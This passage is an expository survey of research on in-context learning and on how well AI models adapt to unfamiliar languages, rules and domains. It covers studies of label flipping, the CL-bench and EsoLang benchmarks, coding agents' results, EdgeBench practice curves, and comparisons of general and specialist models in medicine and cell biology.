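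Fixed weights are therefore a poor reason to deny that a model learns from its prompt. But the result doesn't show that it does, because a prompt that only cues a task the model learned in training also has this effect.

### Selecting, fitting and copying

In one account, the model works out which task from its training the examples belong to. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that predicting text is easier for a model that can infer what kind of document it is in. Biographies, for example, often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish". In symbols:

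p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt), summed over all concepts

A concept is a hidden pattern that shapes a document. Each example raises the probability of the concepts that fit it, until one is far more probable than the rest. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the resulting predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows. One condition is that the right concept was in the pretraining data. When they trained small models on artificial text with five concepts, accuracy rose with more and longer examples, but the models failed on five new concepts.

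Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, also concluded from a mathematical analysis that in-context learning is mostly identifying the task. Real models may fit this account only loosely. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learners must satisfy. The property roughly means that a learner can't expect its own forecasts to drift in a known direction.

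A second account says the model fits a new rule to the examples. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which measures the error on some data and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a simplified attention layer can do the equivalent of one such step on the examples in its prompt. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives the prediction for a rule that starts at zero:

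prediction = η × Σ yᵢ × (xᵢ · x)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and answer in example i, x is the new input, and η is the step size. The sum gives more weight to the answers of examples that resemble the new input, as attention does. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a simplified layer on simple numerical problems, its predictions almost exactly matched those of gradient descent. They expect this to explain only a limited part of what full-sized models do.

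A third account involves circuits called induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. These circuits find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If a prompt contains "Zorb 17" and later "Zorb", the circuits make "17" more likely to come next. This works for an invented word, so it isn't recall of training data, but it doesn't require grasping a rule either. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) describes a related shortcut, in which the model compares the question directly with the examples. The paper warns that this shortcut may fail on questions unlike the examples.

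Copying also depends on pretraining. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, found that Pythia models were worse at continuing patterns made of rarer tokens. They concluded that in-context learning is more than memorization but less than an independent symbolic algorithm.

### A case where the accounts disagree

Suppose a model's pretraining included only two tasks, y = x and y = 4x. A prompt gives the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, followed by the new input 3. The rule is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6.

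A model that selects among known tasks gives each one a weight of exp(−S / 2σ²), where S is the task's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the expected amount of noise. S is 5 for y = x and 20 for y = 4x. If σ² is 0.25, y = x gets about ten trillion times the weight of y = 4x.

A model that learns a new multiplier could use ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line. The ridge estimate of the multiplier is Σxy / (Σx² + σ²), which here is 10 / 5.25, or about 1.9.

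| Method | Answer for 3 |
|---|---|
| Select a known task | 3.0 |
| Copy the answer of the nearest example | 4.0 |
| Fit a line with ridge regression | 5.7 |
| Take one gradient step (η = 0.2) | 6.0 |

Adding the example 5 → 10 moves the ridge answer to 5.95, while the selecting model assigns even more probability to 3. But if the examples were 1 → 1 and 2 → 2, selecting would give 3.0 and ridge regression 2.9, which are hard to tell apart. Testing a model on a familiar task therefore reveals very little about which method it uses.

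The line between selecting and learning isn't completely sharp. Ridge regression is also a form of Bayesian inference, but it starts with every possible multiplier instead of two.

### How many training tasks are enough

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran a larger version of this comparison. Each task was a hidden list of eight multipliers, and each prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples. They trained small transformers on different numbers of tasks, then tested them on new tasks.

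With up to about 64 training tasks, the models behaved like the selecting method, doing very well on known tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, they moved toward ridge regression, the best possible method for new tasks in this setting. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Longer training generally made models below the threshold more like selectors, but it brought models above it closer to ridge regression, even though selecting would have given a lower error on the training tasks.

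The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of the list, while the range of possible tasks grew exponentially. So the models didn't need examples from every part of that range. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the diversity of training tasks in a different way and found a similar shift from a specialized solution to a general one.

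These results are good evidence that training on a limited set of tasks can produce a method that works on others, but the new tasks differed from the old ones only in their multipliers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained a GPT-2 model on mathematical functions and found that it could perform poorly on unfamiliar ones, because it selected from the functions it had learned in pretraining. It is also unclear how to count the "tasks" in a large collection of web text, so we can't tell whether a commercial model has passed the threshold.

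### Wrong labels in the examples

With ordinary language tasks, researchers can test whether a model uses the answers in its examples by replacing those answers with wrong ones. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, up to the size of GPT-3, on 26 datasets covering tasks such as judging sentiment and detecting paraphrases. They gave the models 16 examples of each task. Replacing the correct labels with random ones usually lowered performance by no more than 5 percentage points.

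Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. When the models had to produce the label themselves, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what the texts looked like and which answers were possible.

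Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found in *Memorization in In-Context Learning* that examples in the prompt made models reproduce more memorized training data, and that examples without labels had the strongest effect. Where examples improved performance, the improvement was closely correlated with memorization. This is evidence for recall, although a correlation can't show that memorization caused the improvement.

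However, random labels contain no rule to learn. A person who saw film reviews randomly marked "positive" and "negative" might also ignore the marks and judge the next review normally. Min and colleagues showed that models didn't need correct labels for familiar tasks, but not that models couldn't learn from them.

Flipped labels are a better test because they follow a consistent rule, with every positive review marked "negative" and vice versa. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that small models ignored the flip, while large ones could follow it. Large models were also better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved this ability but increased reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more.

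*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found the same effect in LLaMA and Falcon models, which usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones. A large model can therefore learn new labels from its prompt, but its earlier training may make this harder.

### A stricter standard for learning

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, uses a definition from computational learning theory, under which a learner has learned a task if its error stays below a set limit even when test questions come from a different distribution than the examples. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine artificial tasks, such as checking a path through a maze, and collected 1.89 million predictions per model. The tasks used strings of symbols with little natural language, so the models would have to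 rely on the examples.

Average accuracy peaked with 50 to 100 examples, far more than "few-shot" usually means. With that many examples, instructions made of random words worked nearly as well as real ones, which suggests that the models learned the task mostly from the examples.

The learning was uneven, though. Average accuracy peaked at 94% for finding a pattern in a string but only 63% for checking a complete maze solution, although a very simple type of machine can do both. Accuracy also fell as the test questions became less like the examples, especially when the models had to write out their reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it.

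The standard is demanding. When de Wynter trained conventional methods, such as decision trees, on five of the tasks, they did worse on unfamiliar distributions in four of them. These methods beat the language models' average performance in about half of the comparisons, but they had 2,000 training examples, while the language models had at most 100 in a prompt. The study left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but to have some of the same weaknesses.

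### Encoding a new meaning without being able to use it

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between taking in a new structure and using it. The researchers placed unrelated words at random on a hidden grid. They then gave models a long list of the words visited on a random walk, in which each step went to a neighbouring word. Because the placement was random, the models couldn't recall it from training.

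In four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights, words that were close together on the grid came to have similar internal representations. The researchers then showed the models a rule, such as "move two squares down", using only example pairs of words, and asked them to apply it to a new word.

The open models did poorly, with best results of about 40% on a grid of 16 words. Guessing any neighbour would have been right 33% of the time for a rule that moved one square, but never for the two-square rule, so 40% on the two-square rule shows some use of the grid's structure. When the researchers stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored over 75%. So the models could often learn the rule but had trouble applying it to a map they had inferred themselves.

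GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in text before answering, did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When given explicit coordinates, the two Gemini models tested were almost perfect. These models are more than a year old, so the best models of late 2026 may do better on grids. The experiment is still a good reason to ask a model to use a new idea in a second task, because continuing the original pattern is easier.

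### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

The experiment with invented languages by Ghosh and colleagues only partly supports the idea that fine-tuning produces deeper learning than a prompt because it changes the weights. Their strictest test used invalid strings with just one error. A score of 0.5 on this test is guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Fine-tuning on enough samples, such as 512, brought all 18 models above 0.99 on new strings from the same language. Prompting with up to 32 samples was less consistent, with average scores ranging from 0.59 for the Llama 3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen models. Prompting also did worst with tokens that had barely appeared in pretraining, much as Niu et al. found for copied patterns.

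Fine-tuning lost this advantage on altered languages, which the researchers made by changing between one and five of the grammar rules. Both methods failed on all but the language closest to the original, but this is weak evidence against either, because the sample strings contained no information about the changed rules. The tie may also be specific to these languages, since fine-tuning generalized better in the researchers' test with ordinary English sentences.

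### Judging a closed model from its answers

Someone testing a commercial model usually can't inspect its weights or training data, but can still change the prompt and see what happens. Suppose a company says its model learned to sort customer emails into four queues from 12 examples. A tester could try these changes:

| Change | If the examples only identify a known task | If the model learns from them |
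|---|---|---|
| Describe the task but remove the examples | Accuracy barely falls | Accuracy falls a lot |
| Swap the queue names consistently | It keeps using the usual meanings | It follows the swap |
| Add examples of an unusual sorting rule | It keeps making the same errors | Errors become rarer |
| Ask it to use the rule in another task | It returns to familiar habits | It applies the new rule |

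If the model sorts new emails correctly using codes that the tester assigned at random, it must have learned the assignment from the prompt, though its ability to tell a complaint from a refund request probably came from pretraining. Benchmarks such as CL-bench and tests with esoteric programming languages apply the same idea to larger sets of new rules. The tester still has to check that the test material wasn't in the training data.

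A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to learn the rule, the codes may contain tokens it handles poorly, or instruction tuning may have made it keep using the usual meanings. Trying several sets of codes and more examples can help separate these explanations.

Researchers can't identify the mechanism from a model's answers alone, because ridge regression and enough small gradient steps can give nearly the same predictions. They also can't tell from those answers how far the learning will extend. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) argues that researchers should study how a model's ability to learn a new task depends on how that task relates to the ones in its training. With a closed model, outsiders know only part of that relationship. They can conclude that the model learned this sorting rule from 12 examples, but they would need to test much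 less familiar rules before concluding that it can learn new rules in general.

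## Testing models on unfamiliar languages and rules

Kalamang, a language of the Karas Islands in West Papua, has almost no presence on the web, so its rules are far less familiar to a language model than a company's system for sorting email. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues used it in a test called Machine Translation from One Book. They gave language models a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a small set of translated sentences, and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English.

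The grammar mixes explanations with translated examples. One passage explains that adding *-et* to *leng* ("village") gives *lenget* ("villager"), and that the ending *-at* marks the object of the sentence. It is followed by the example *ma sontum lengetat merengguen*, "He gathered the village people." A model that had learned the explanation could mark the object in any sentence, but one that had only the example could still translate similar sentences by matching words and copying patterns.

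*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) separated the book's grammatical explanations from its translated example sentences and traced most of the benefit to the examples. The models did adapt to a language they barely knew, but mostly as they would in ordinary few-shot use. This gives much less support to the idea that a model can read a grammar and apply its rules.

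Other researchers have since reused the test. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) had models propose features of Kalamang grammar from examples, then gave them the resulting sketch to help them translate. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on compact representations of long texts, notes that the most important chapters alone take up about 100,000 tokens. With the word list and sentences added, the material is more than Llama 3 models can take in at once, so a model may fail because the book doesn't fit. The grammar came out in 2022, so a high score from a model of late 2026 would also need a check that the book wasn't in its training data.

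### Learning from a document

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, tested learning from documents on a larger scale with CL-bench, released in February. Subject experts prepared 500 contexts, such as the laws of an invented country, the rules of a new game or the manual for a fictional drone service. They made up some of the material, altered real facts for some, and took the rest from niche or very recent sources. They then wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on these contexts.

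Ten leading models from late 2025 solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 scored highest at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1% and GPT-5.2 at 18.1%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored lowest at 13.2%. These scores are about a year old, and newer models may appear on the test's public leaderboard, which the research group Epoch AI follows.

To check that the contexts mattered, Dou and colleagues removed them from 1,000 tasks. GPT-5.1's score fell to 0.9%, so its successes had come from the contexts and not from recall. Some domains in the test are still partly familiar, since an invented legal system has statutes, precedents and courts, as real ones do. Dou and colleagues say that the knowledge is new while the model brings the reasoning.

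The models did best when a document stated the rules plainly. On tasks about regulations, all ten scored above 29%, and GPT-5.1 scored above 40%. They averaged 11.8% when they had to infer a law from data or work inside a simulated environment. This is compatible with the Kalamang result, where examples helped more than explanations, because a translated sentence is very close to the answer a translator needs, while a table of measurements has to be analyzed first.

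Most models also did worse with longer contexts, solving about 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens but only 5% to 10% with contexts over 32,000. Some failures that look like an inability to learn new rules may instead be trouble keeping track of a long document.

### What all-or-nothing marking does to the score

An answer passes a CL-bench task only if it meets all of the task's criteria, which average 16.6 per task. In one physics task, GPT-5.2 correctly calculated the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field, but it failed because it didn't justify an assumption about the field's direction or give the units of the position data.

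A simple calculation shows how harsh this is. Suppose a model has the same chance p of meeting each criterion, and the criteria are independent. Its chance of passing an average task is then:

p^16.6

On these assumptions, a model with a 92% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only about 25% of tasks, close to GPT-5.1's actual score. With a 95% chance, it would pass about 43%.

Real mistakes aren't independent, however, as the companion test *CL-bench Life* (April 2026) shows. The test, from the same institutions, uses 405 tasks based on everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and exercise logs. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 19.3%, and ten models averaged 13.8%. When the researchers required an answer to meet only 60% of its criteria, GPT-5.4 passed about 77% of tasks.

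Many of GPT-5.4's failures were therefore partly right, so the strict score understates how much the model learned from its contexts. But a substantial minority of its answers were badly wrong. GPT-5.4 fell short of the 60% standard on almost a quarter of tasks. A model with the same strict score of 19.3% but independent errors would have met that standard on nearly every task, so GPT-5.4's errors came in clusters.

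Some criteria also have little to do with learning. In CL-bench, 35% of GPT-5.1's failures included a formatting error, although ignoring the context (55%) and misusing it (62%) were more common, and some failures fell into more than one category. In one *CL-bench Life* task, GPT-5.4 had to find the biggest recurring drain in four months of bank statements. It correctly identified convenience stores but got the monthly totals wrong. The statements contain new facts but hardly a new domain, and the mistake was mainly in arithmetic and bookkeeping. *CL-bench Life* is therefore weaker evidence about adapting to new domains than the original test.

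Neither figure shows that models learn worse than people. Dou and colleagues had no human baseline, and they explain that a fair one would be hard to arrange because the experts already know the material and beginners may lack the background to follow it. A beginner who studied an unfamiliar manual for an hour might also miss at least one criterion out of sixteen.

### Programming in rare languages

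Programs are easier to mark, because a computer can run them and compare the output with the right answer. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) asked models to solve 80 standard programming problems in five esoteric languages, which are designed to be strange rather than useful. The problems ranged from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. A program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests for its problem.

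For each language, the table gives the number of public GitHub repositories tagged with its name and GPT-5.4's best score across five prompting methods. Python has 684,596 such repositories.

| Language | How it works | Repositories | GPT-5.4, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight commands that move along a row of memory cells and change them | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning | 125 | 0% |
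| Befunge-98 | Instructions lie on a grid, and the program can run in any direction | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Everything is a function applied to other functions | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The program reads as the script of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

In Python and JavaScript, the best of the five models tested solved all 80 problems. In the esoteric languages, no model scored above 11.2%, even though every prompt included the language's documentation. In the basic tests, which gave either no worked examples or three, the models solved only problems from the easiest of four levels. The average score was 0.8 percentage points higher with three examples than with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

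Examples can help more when a language resembles one the model knows. Sharma and Chopra contrast their result with a 2025 study by Michael Wang and colleagues, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a compact language based on Python. Few-shot prompting gave models much less to transfer in a language made of spaces and tabs.

The esoteric languages are hard by design as well as unfamiliar, so the gap between them and Python doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone. Even a fluent Brainfuck programmer needs a long string of symbols for a task that takes one line of Python. GPT-5.4's errors suggest that both causes contributed to the gap. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its attempts weren't valid programs, which suggests it hadn't learned the basic syntax. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it more often wrote programs that ran but gave the wrong output,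 for example because of a mistake in tracking a memory cell.

### The same languages with an interpreter and a workspace

Three months later, the strongest models got very different results. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six models a workspace where they could edit files, keep notes and code, and run programs as often as they liked. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order. It could submit up to three programs per problem, and after each submission it learned only how many of six hidden tests the program had passed. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

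| Agent, June 2026 | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (very high effort) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
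| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

Both studies tested GPT-5.4, and its score in Whitespace rose from 0% to 100%. The March study already gave it up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter, so feedback alone doesn't explain the change. In June it could also test as many ideas as it needed and reuse code from earlier problems. The better harness wasn't enough for Kimi K2.5, which was also in both studies. It improved in Whitespace but stayed below 7% in the other three languages.

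The same six models scored within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real Python projects, compared with a range of 88.4 points in the esoteric languages. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% on the Python repairs, slightly below Claude Opus 4.6 at 79.6%. High scores in a familiar domain were therefore a poor guide to how well these models would do in an unfamiliar one.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often used metaprogramming, writing Python programs that generated the code instead of writing it directly. On one early problem, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program it had written directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test.

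The generator helps because Brainfuck has no variable names, so a programmer has to remember that, for example, the running total is in the fourth cell and the pointer is at the ninth. In a Python generator, the programmer can name the fourth cell "total" and have the program calculate the pointer moves. When the researchers banned generators, Opus's score in Brainfuck fell from 64 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4's from 79 to 29. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked about as well as Python ones for GPT-5.4, while Opus did somewhat worse with Rust.

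### Is this adaptation or a way round it?

A sceptic can say that the agents turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. They worked mostly in Python, the language they probably know best, and did far worse when they had to work directly in Brainfuck. People have also written many compilers that translate ordinary code into Brainfuck, so the strategy may have been in the training data. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect that data, and they don't claim that the languages were entirely new to the models.

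However, an agent can't write a correct generator without learning how the target language behaves. If it misunderstands what a Brainfuck loop does, every program it generates will contain the mistake. An experienced human programmer would probably build a similar tool, and few people would say the programmer had failed to adapt. Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems, compared with a best result of 6.2% in March. According to Sharma and colleagues, banning generators made little difference in Whitespace and Shakespeare, so the perfect scores there don't depend on them.

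Another experiment helps to show that two of the weaker models, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, could use helper code but couldn't write it themselves, while Haiku 4.5 could do neither. The researchers first gave all three models written advice to build generators and test the results. In Brainfuck, Sonnet solved 12 problems with or without the advice, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8. The researchers then added a small library of working helper code, taken mostly from Opus's sessions, which contained no solutions to the test problems. With it, Sonnet solved 64 problems and GPT-5.4 mini 53, but Haiku only 7.

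For someone who needs working programs, this is very successful adaptation. It counts for less under Chollet's formula, because knowing Python and how compilers work is a large prior. It also depends on exact rules and an interpreter that reveals mistakes at once. Kalamang has no such interpreter, so an agent could write a Python program that adds the right endings to nouns, but it couldn't run the sentence to find out whether a speaker would understand it. The June result is good evidence of adaptation to domains such as a company's private programming language, but much weaker evidence for domains where feedback is slow or vague.

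### Twelve hours of practice

In July 2026, ByteDance's Seed team measured how agents' performance grows with more time to practise, using *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, office work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on a task. The agents worked for 12 hours, testing ideas in their own workspace and submitting their best work to a separate judge, which returned scores or comments.

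Progress on a single task was usually uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, it closely followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

- S(t) is the average of the best scores reached after t hours.
- S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
- t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of that ceiling.
- β controls how steeply the score rises around that point.

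For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted curve levels off at a score of 55 out of 100 and reaches half of that, about 28, after 0.8 hours (48 minutes). With the fitted exponent of 0.93, the curve gives a score of about 51 at 12 hours, close to the measured 51.3. On this curve, Opus 4.8 made more than half of its 12-hour progress in the first 48 minutes, and another 12 hours would add only about two points.

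After 12 hours, GPT-5.5 scored 48.4, GPT-5.4 scored 39.3, GLM-5.1 scored 37.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 31.0. The fitted ceilings are less reliable than these scores. GLM-5.1's ceiling of 0.63 is higher than Opus 4.8's, but its curve would take about a month to reach 90% of that ceiling, and the longest runs in the study lasted 72 hours.

The Seed team explains the curve by treating a task as many small pieces of progress, each of which makes others easier to reach. Growth is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to gain. If x is the share of the ceiling already reached, it grows at a rate of β × x × (1 − x) per unit of log t. Solving this equation gives the curve above. The explanation is plausible, but the good fit is weak evidence for it, because three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about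 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one.

A curve can also rise without the agent learning, because the score is the best result so far. It can never fall, and more attempts give more chances to get lucky. The researchers tested this with Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. A single 12-hour run, in which the agent kept its files and feedback, reached 43.0. The best of six separate two-hour runs, each starting from nothing, reached 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is good evidence that the agent used what it had learned earlier, though repeated attempts also account for part of the rise.

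To compare learning speeds, the researchers chose 18 tasks on which different models' first attempts scored similarly, averaging about 7 points, and measured how much each model improved over two hours. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, improved about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. Across the leading models, the gain doubled roughly every three months. This supports the progress claim fairly directly, because similar starting scores make it less likely that the newer models just knew more at the start. They may still have had more knowledge that became useful later in the run, and 18 tasks are a small sample for a general trend.

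Most EdgeBench tasks are also in domains that models know well, such as programming and mathematics. The eight games come closer to testing unfamiliar rules, since each run generates a different world and people typically need tens of hours to master a game. After 12 hours, Opus 4.8 averaged 39.3 on the games and 67.4 on the software tasks, while GPT-5.5 averaged 39.1 and 65.0.

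## Comparing adapted general models with specialist models

EdgeBench compares general models with one another. A hospital or factory choosing a model also needs to know whether a general model does better than a specialist built for the job. If the general model does better after only a little adaptation, pretraining has given it a head start. But these comparisons are easy to get wrong, and some published wins, for both specialist and foundation models, have disappeared when other researchers repeated the work more carefully.

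### What a fair comparison needs

The specialist and the general model should get the same information about the task. Suppose a specialist is trained on 10,000 labeled scans, while a general model is given only five in its prompt. If the specialist performs better, the extra scans may be the only reason, and fine-tuning the general model on them might eliminate the difference.

Testers should also put equal effort into every system they compare, and at least one system should be very simple. If 90% of patients don't have a disease, a program that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, so a model with 91% accuracy may have learned very little.

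The test cases should come from a source that supplied no training data, such as another hospital. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, a model can learn to recognize that machine's X-rays instead of the disease. Randomly splitting the hospital's X-rays into training and test sets won't reveal this, because both sets will include X-rays from the portable machine.

Small numbers of trials also make comparisons unreliable, especially with robots, where each trial takes time. If two robots each really succeed half the time and each makes 25 attempts, their scores will differ by at least five successes, such as 15 against 10, in about one comparison in five.

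### Medicine

In 2023, the best scores on medical exam questions came from models with extra medical training, such as Google's Med-PaLM 2. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori and colleagues (2023) tried to beat them with GPT-4 and better prompts. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes the three parts of their method, Medprompt. For each exam question, software finds similar solved questions and adds them to the prompt, along with step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them. GPT-4 then answers the exam question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the method combines the results.

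GPT-4 with Medprompt set records on all nine datasets in a standard medical collection. On MedQA, which uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model and became the first model to score above 90%. This means it answered at most four more questions correctly per hundred.

The result shows that a general model, GPT-4, could outperform Med-PaLM 2 without medical fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that medical training is useless. The two models came from different companies and had different base models, so GPT-4 may have done better because its base model was stronger.

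In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical language models and two medical image-and-text models with the general models they were built from. The models in each pair differed only in that the medical one had further pretraining on medical material, much of it research papers. The researchers used practice questions to choose the best prompt for each model separately, from up to 110 combinations of format and worked examples. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win only if one model stayed ahead in nearly all the samples.

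With three examples in the prompt, the medical language models beat their own base models in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and lost in 38.2%. The researchers also showed that using one fixed prompt for every model and not accounting for chance made medical training look more useful than it was, which could explain why earlier studies reached more favorable conclusions.

The general models had probably already trained on much of the same medical literature, though most of their developers hadn't published enough detail for anyone to check. The models' exam success is therefore weak evidence of quick adaptation, because medicine wasn't new to them.

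The study was limited to models with at most 70 billion weights and to questions with a fixed set of right answers. An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), added questions about clinical notes and a comparison after fine-tuning. It found that medical adaptation had limited impact overall.

General models have become much stronger since then, so a medical model built on an older one starts further behind. In late 2026, exam scores can't establish which kind of model is better, because a 2023 model already scored above 90% on one such test, leaving little room to distinguish two good models. Tests on private hospital records are more informative, since a general model is less likely to have trained on them. Anyone selling a medical model should also be able to report how its base model scores with an equally good prompt.

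### Cells and genes

Foundation models get less help from web data in single-cell biology. Sequencing can measure the activity of roughly 20,000 genes in each of thousands of cells. Developers have pretrained models on data from tens of millions of cells by hiding some of the genes and training the models to fill them in, much as language models fill in words. They hope the models will learn general facts about cells that biologists can use for new tasks.

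Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, tested two well-known models, Geneformer and scGPT, on five datasets with no further training. One task was to group cells by type, which biologists often have to do before they have any labels for fine-tuning. They compared the models with two established methods, Harmony and scVI, and a very simple one that keeps the 2,000 genes whose activity varies most from cell to cell.

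Overall, the simple method grouped cells better than either foundation model. scGPT outperformed the simple method, Harmony and scVI on only one dataset, of blood cells. Harmony and scVI had the advantage of being fitted to each test dataset, but the simple method only selected genes, so its better results are harder to attribute to such fitting.

scGPT had an advantage of its own, because its pretraining data included two of the five datasets. This didn't reliably help it group cells. On a second task, which was to remove differences caused by laboratories' methods while keeping the biological ones, scGPT's wins over the established methods came on those same two datasets. Kedzierska and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had learned something general or had benefited from seeing the data before.

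Broader pretraining wasn't clearly better either. A version of scGPT pretrained on 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells did slightly better than one pretrained on 33 million cells from across the body, even on tissues other than blood and bone marrow.

It is harder to predict what happens when a biologist switches genes on or off, but accurate predictions could save drug researchers many experiments. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. Their first dataset came from human cancer cells in which other researchers had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The team fine-tuned the models on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then used them to predict the effects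 of the other half. They repeated this with five random splits of the pairs.

One baseline predicted that nothing would change. The other added the two separate effects:

predicted activity = activity with A changed + activity with B changed − normal activity

Activity here is on a logarithmic scale. If a gene's activity is normally 2.0 but rises to 3.0 when A changes and to 2.5 when B changes, the baseline adds the two increases and predicts 3.5 when both change. The baseline doesn't use the data on pairs, yet every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error.

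The additive baseline does well partly because surprises are rare. Of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, the researchers found 5,035, or about 4%, that clearly differed from the sum. The deep-learning models found these surprises no better than the baseline that predicted no change. This weakens a possible defense of foundation models, that the surprises are what biologists want to predict and simple addition misses all of them. For most genes, three of the foundation models gave the same prediction whichever genes the biologists had altered.

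Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested changes to genes whose alteration was absent from the models' training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of the training results. They had asked the models' developers to check the code, which makes a simple mistake less likely. Still, they used only four datasets, all from laboratory-grown cell lines, and some developers had deliberately left cancer cells out of pretraining.

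Transfer did work in one case, when the researchers gave the linear model descriptions of gene changes learned from a different cell line. It then consistently beat everything else. Pretraining on large collections of unaltered cells had added little. Such collections show which genes tend to be active together, but they may not show which gene controls which. A few thousand experiments that alter genes can be more informative about control than millions of observations of unaltered cells.

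A model's representation of a cell may also lose information. Geneformer's input is a list of genes ranked by activity, and *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* (2026) points out that ranking plays down absolute amounts. If a gene's activity doubles but it stays 40th in the ranking, its place in the input doesn't change.

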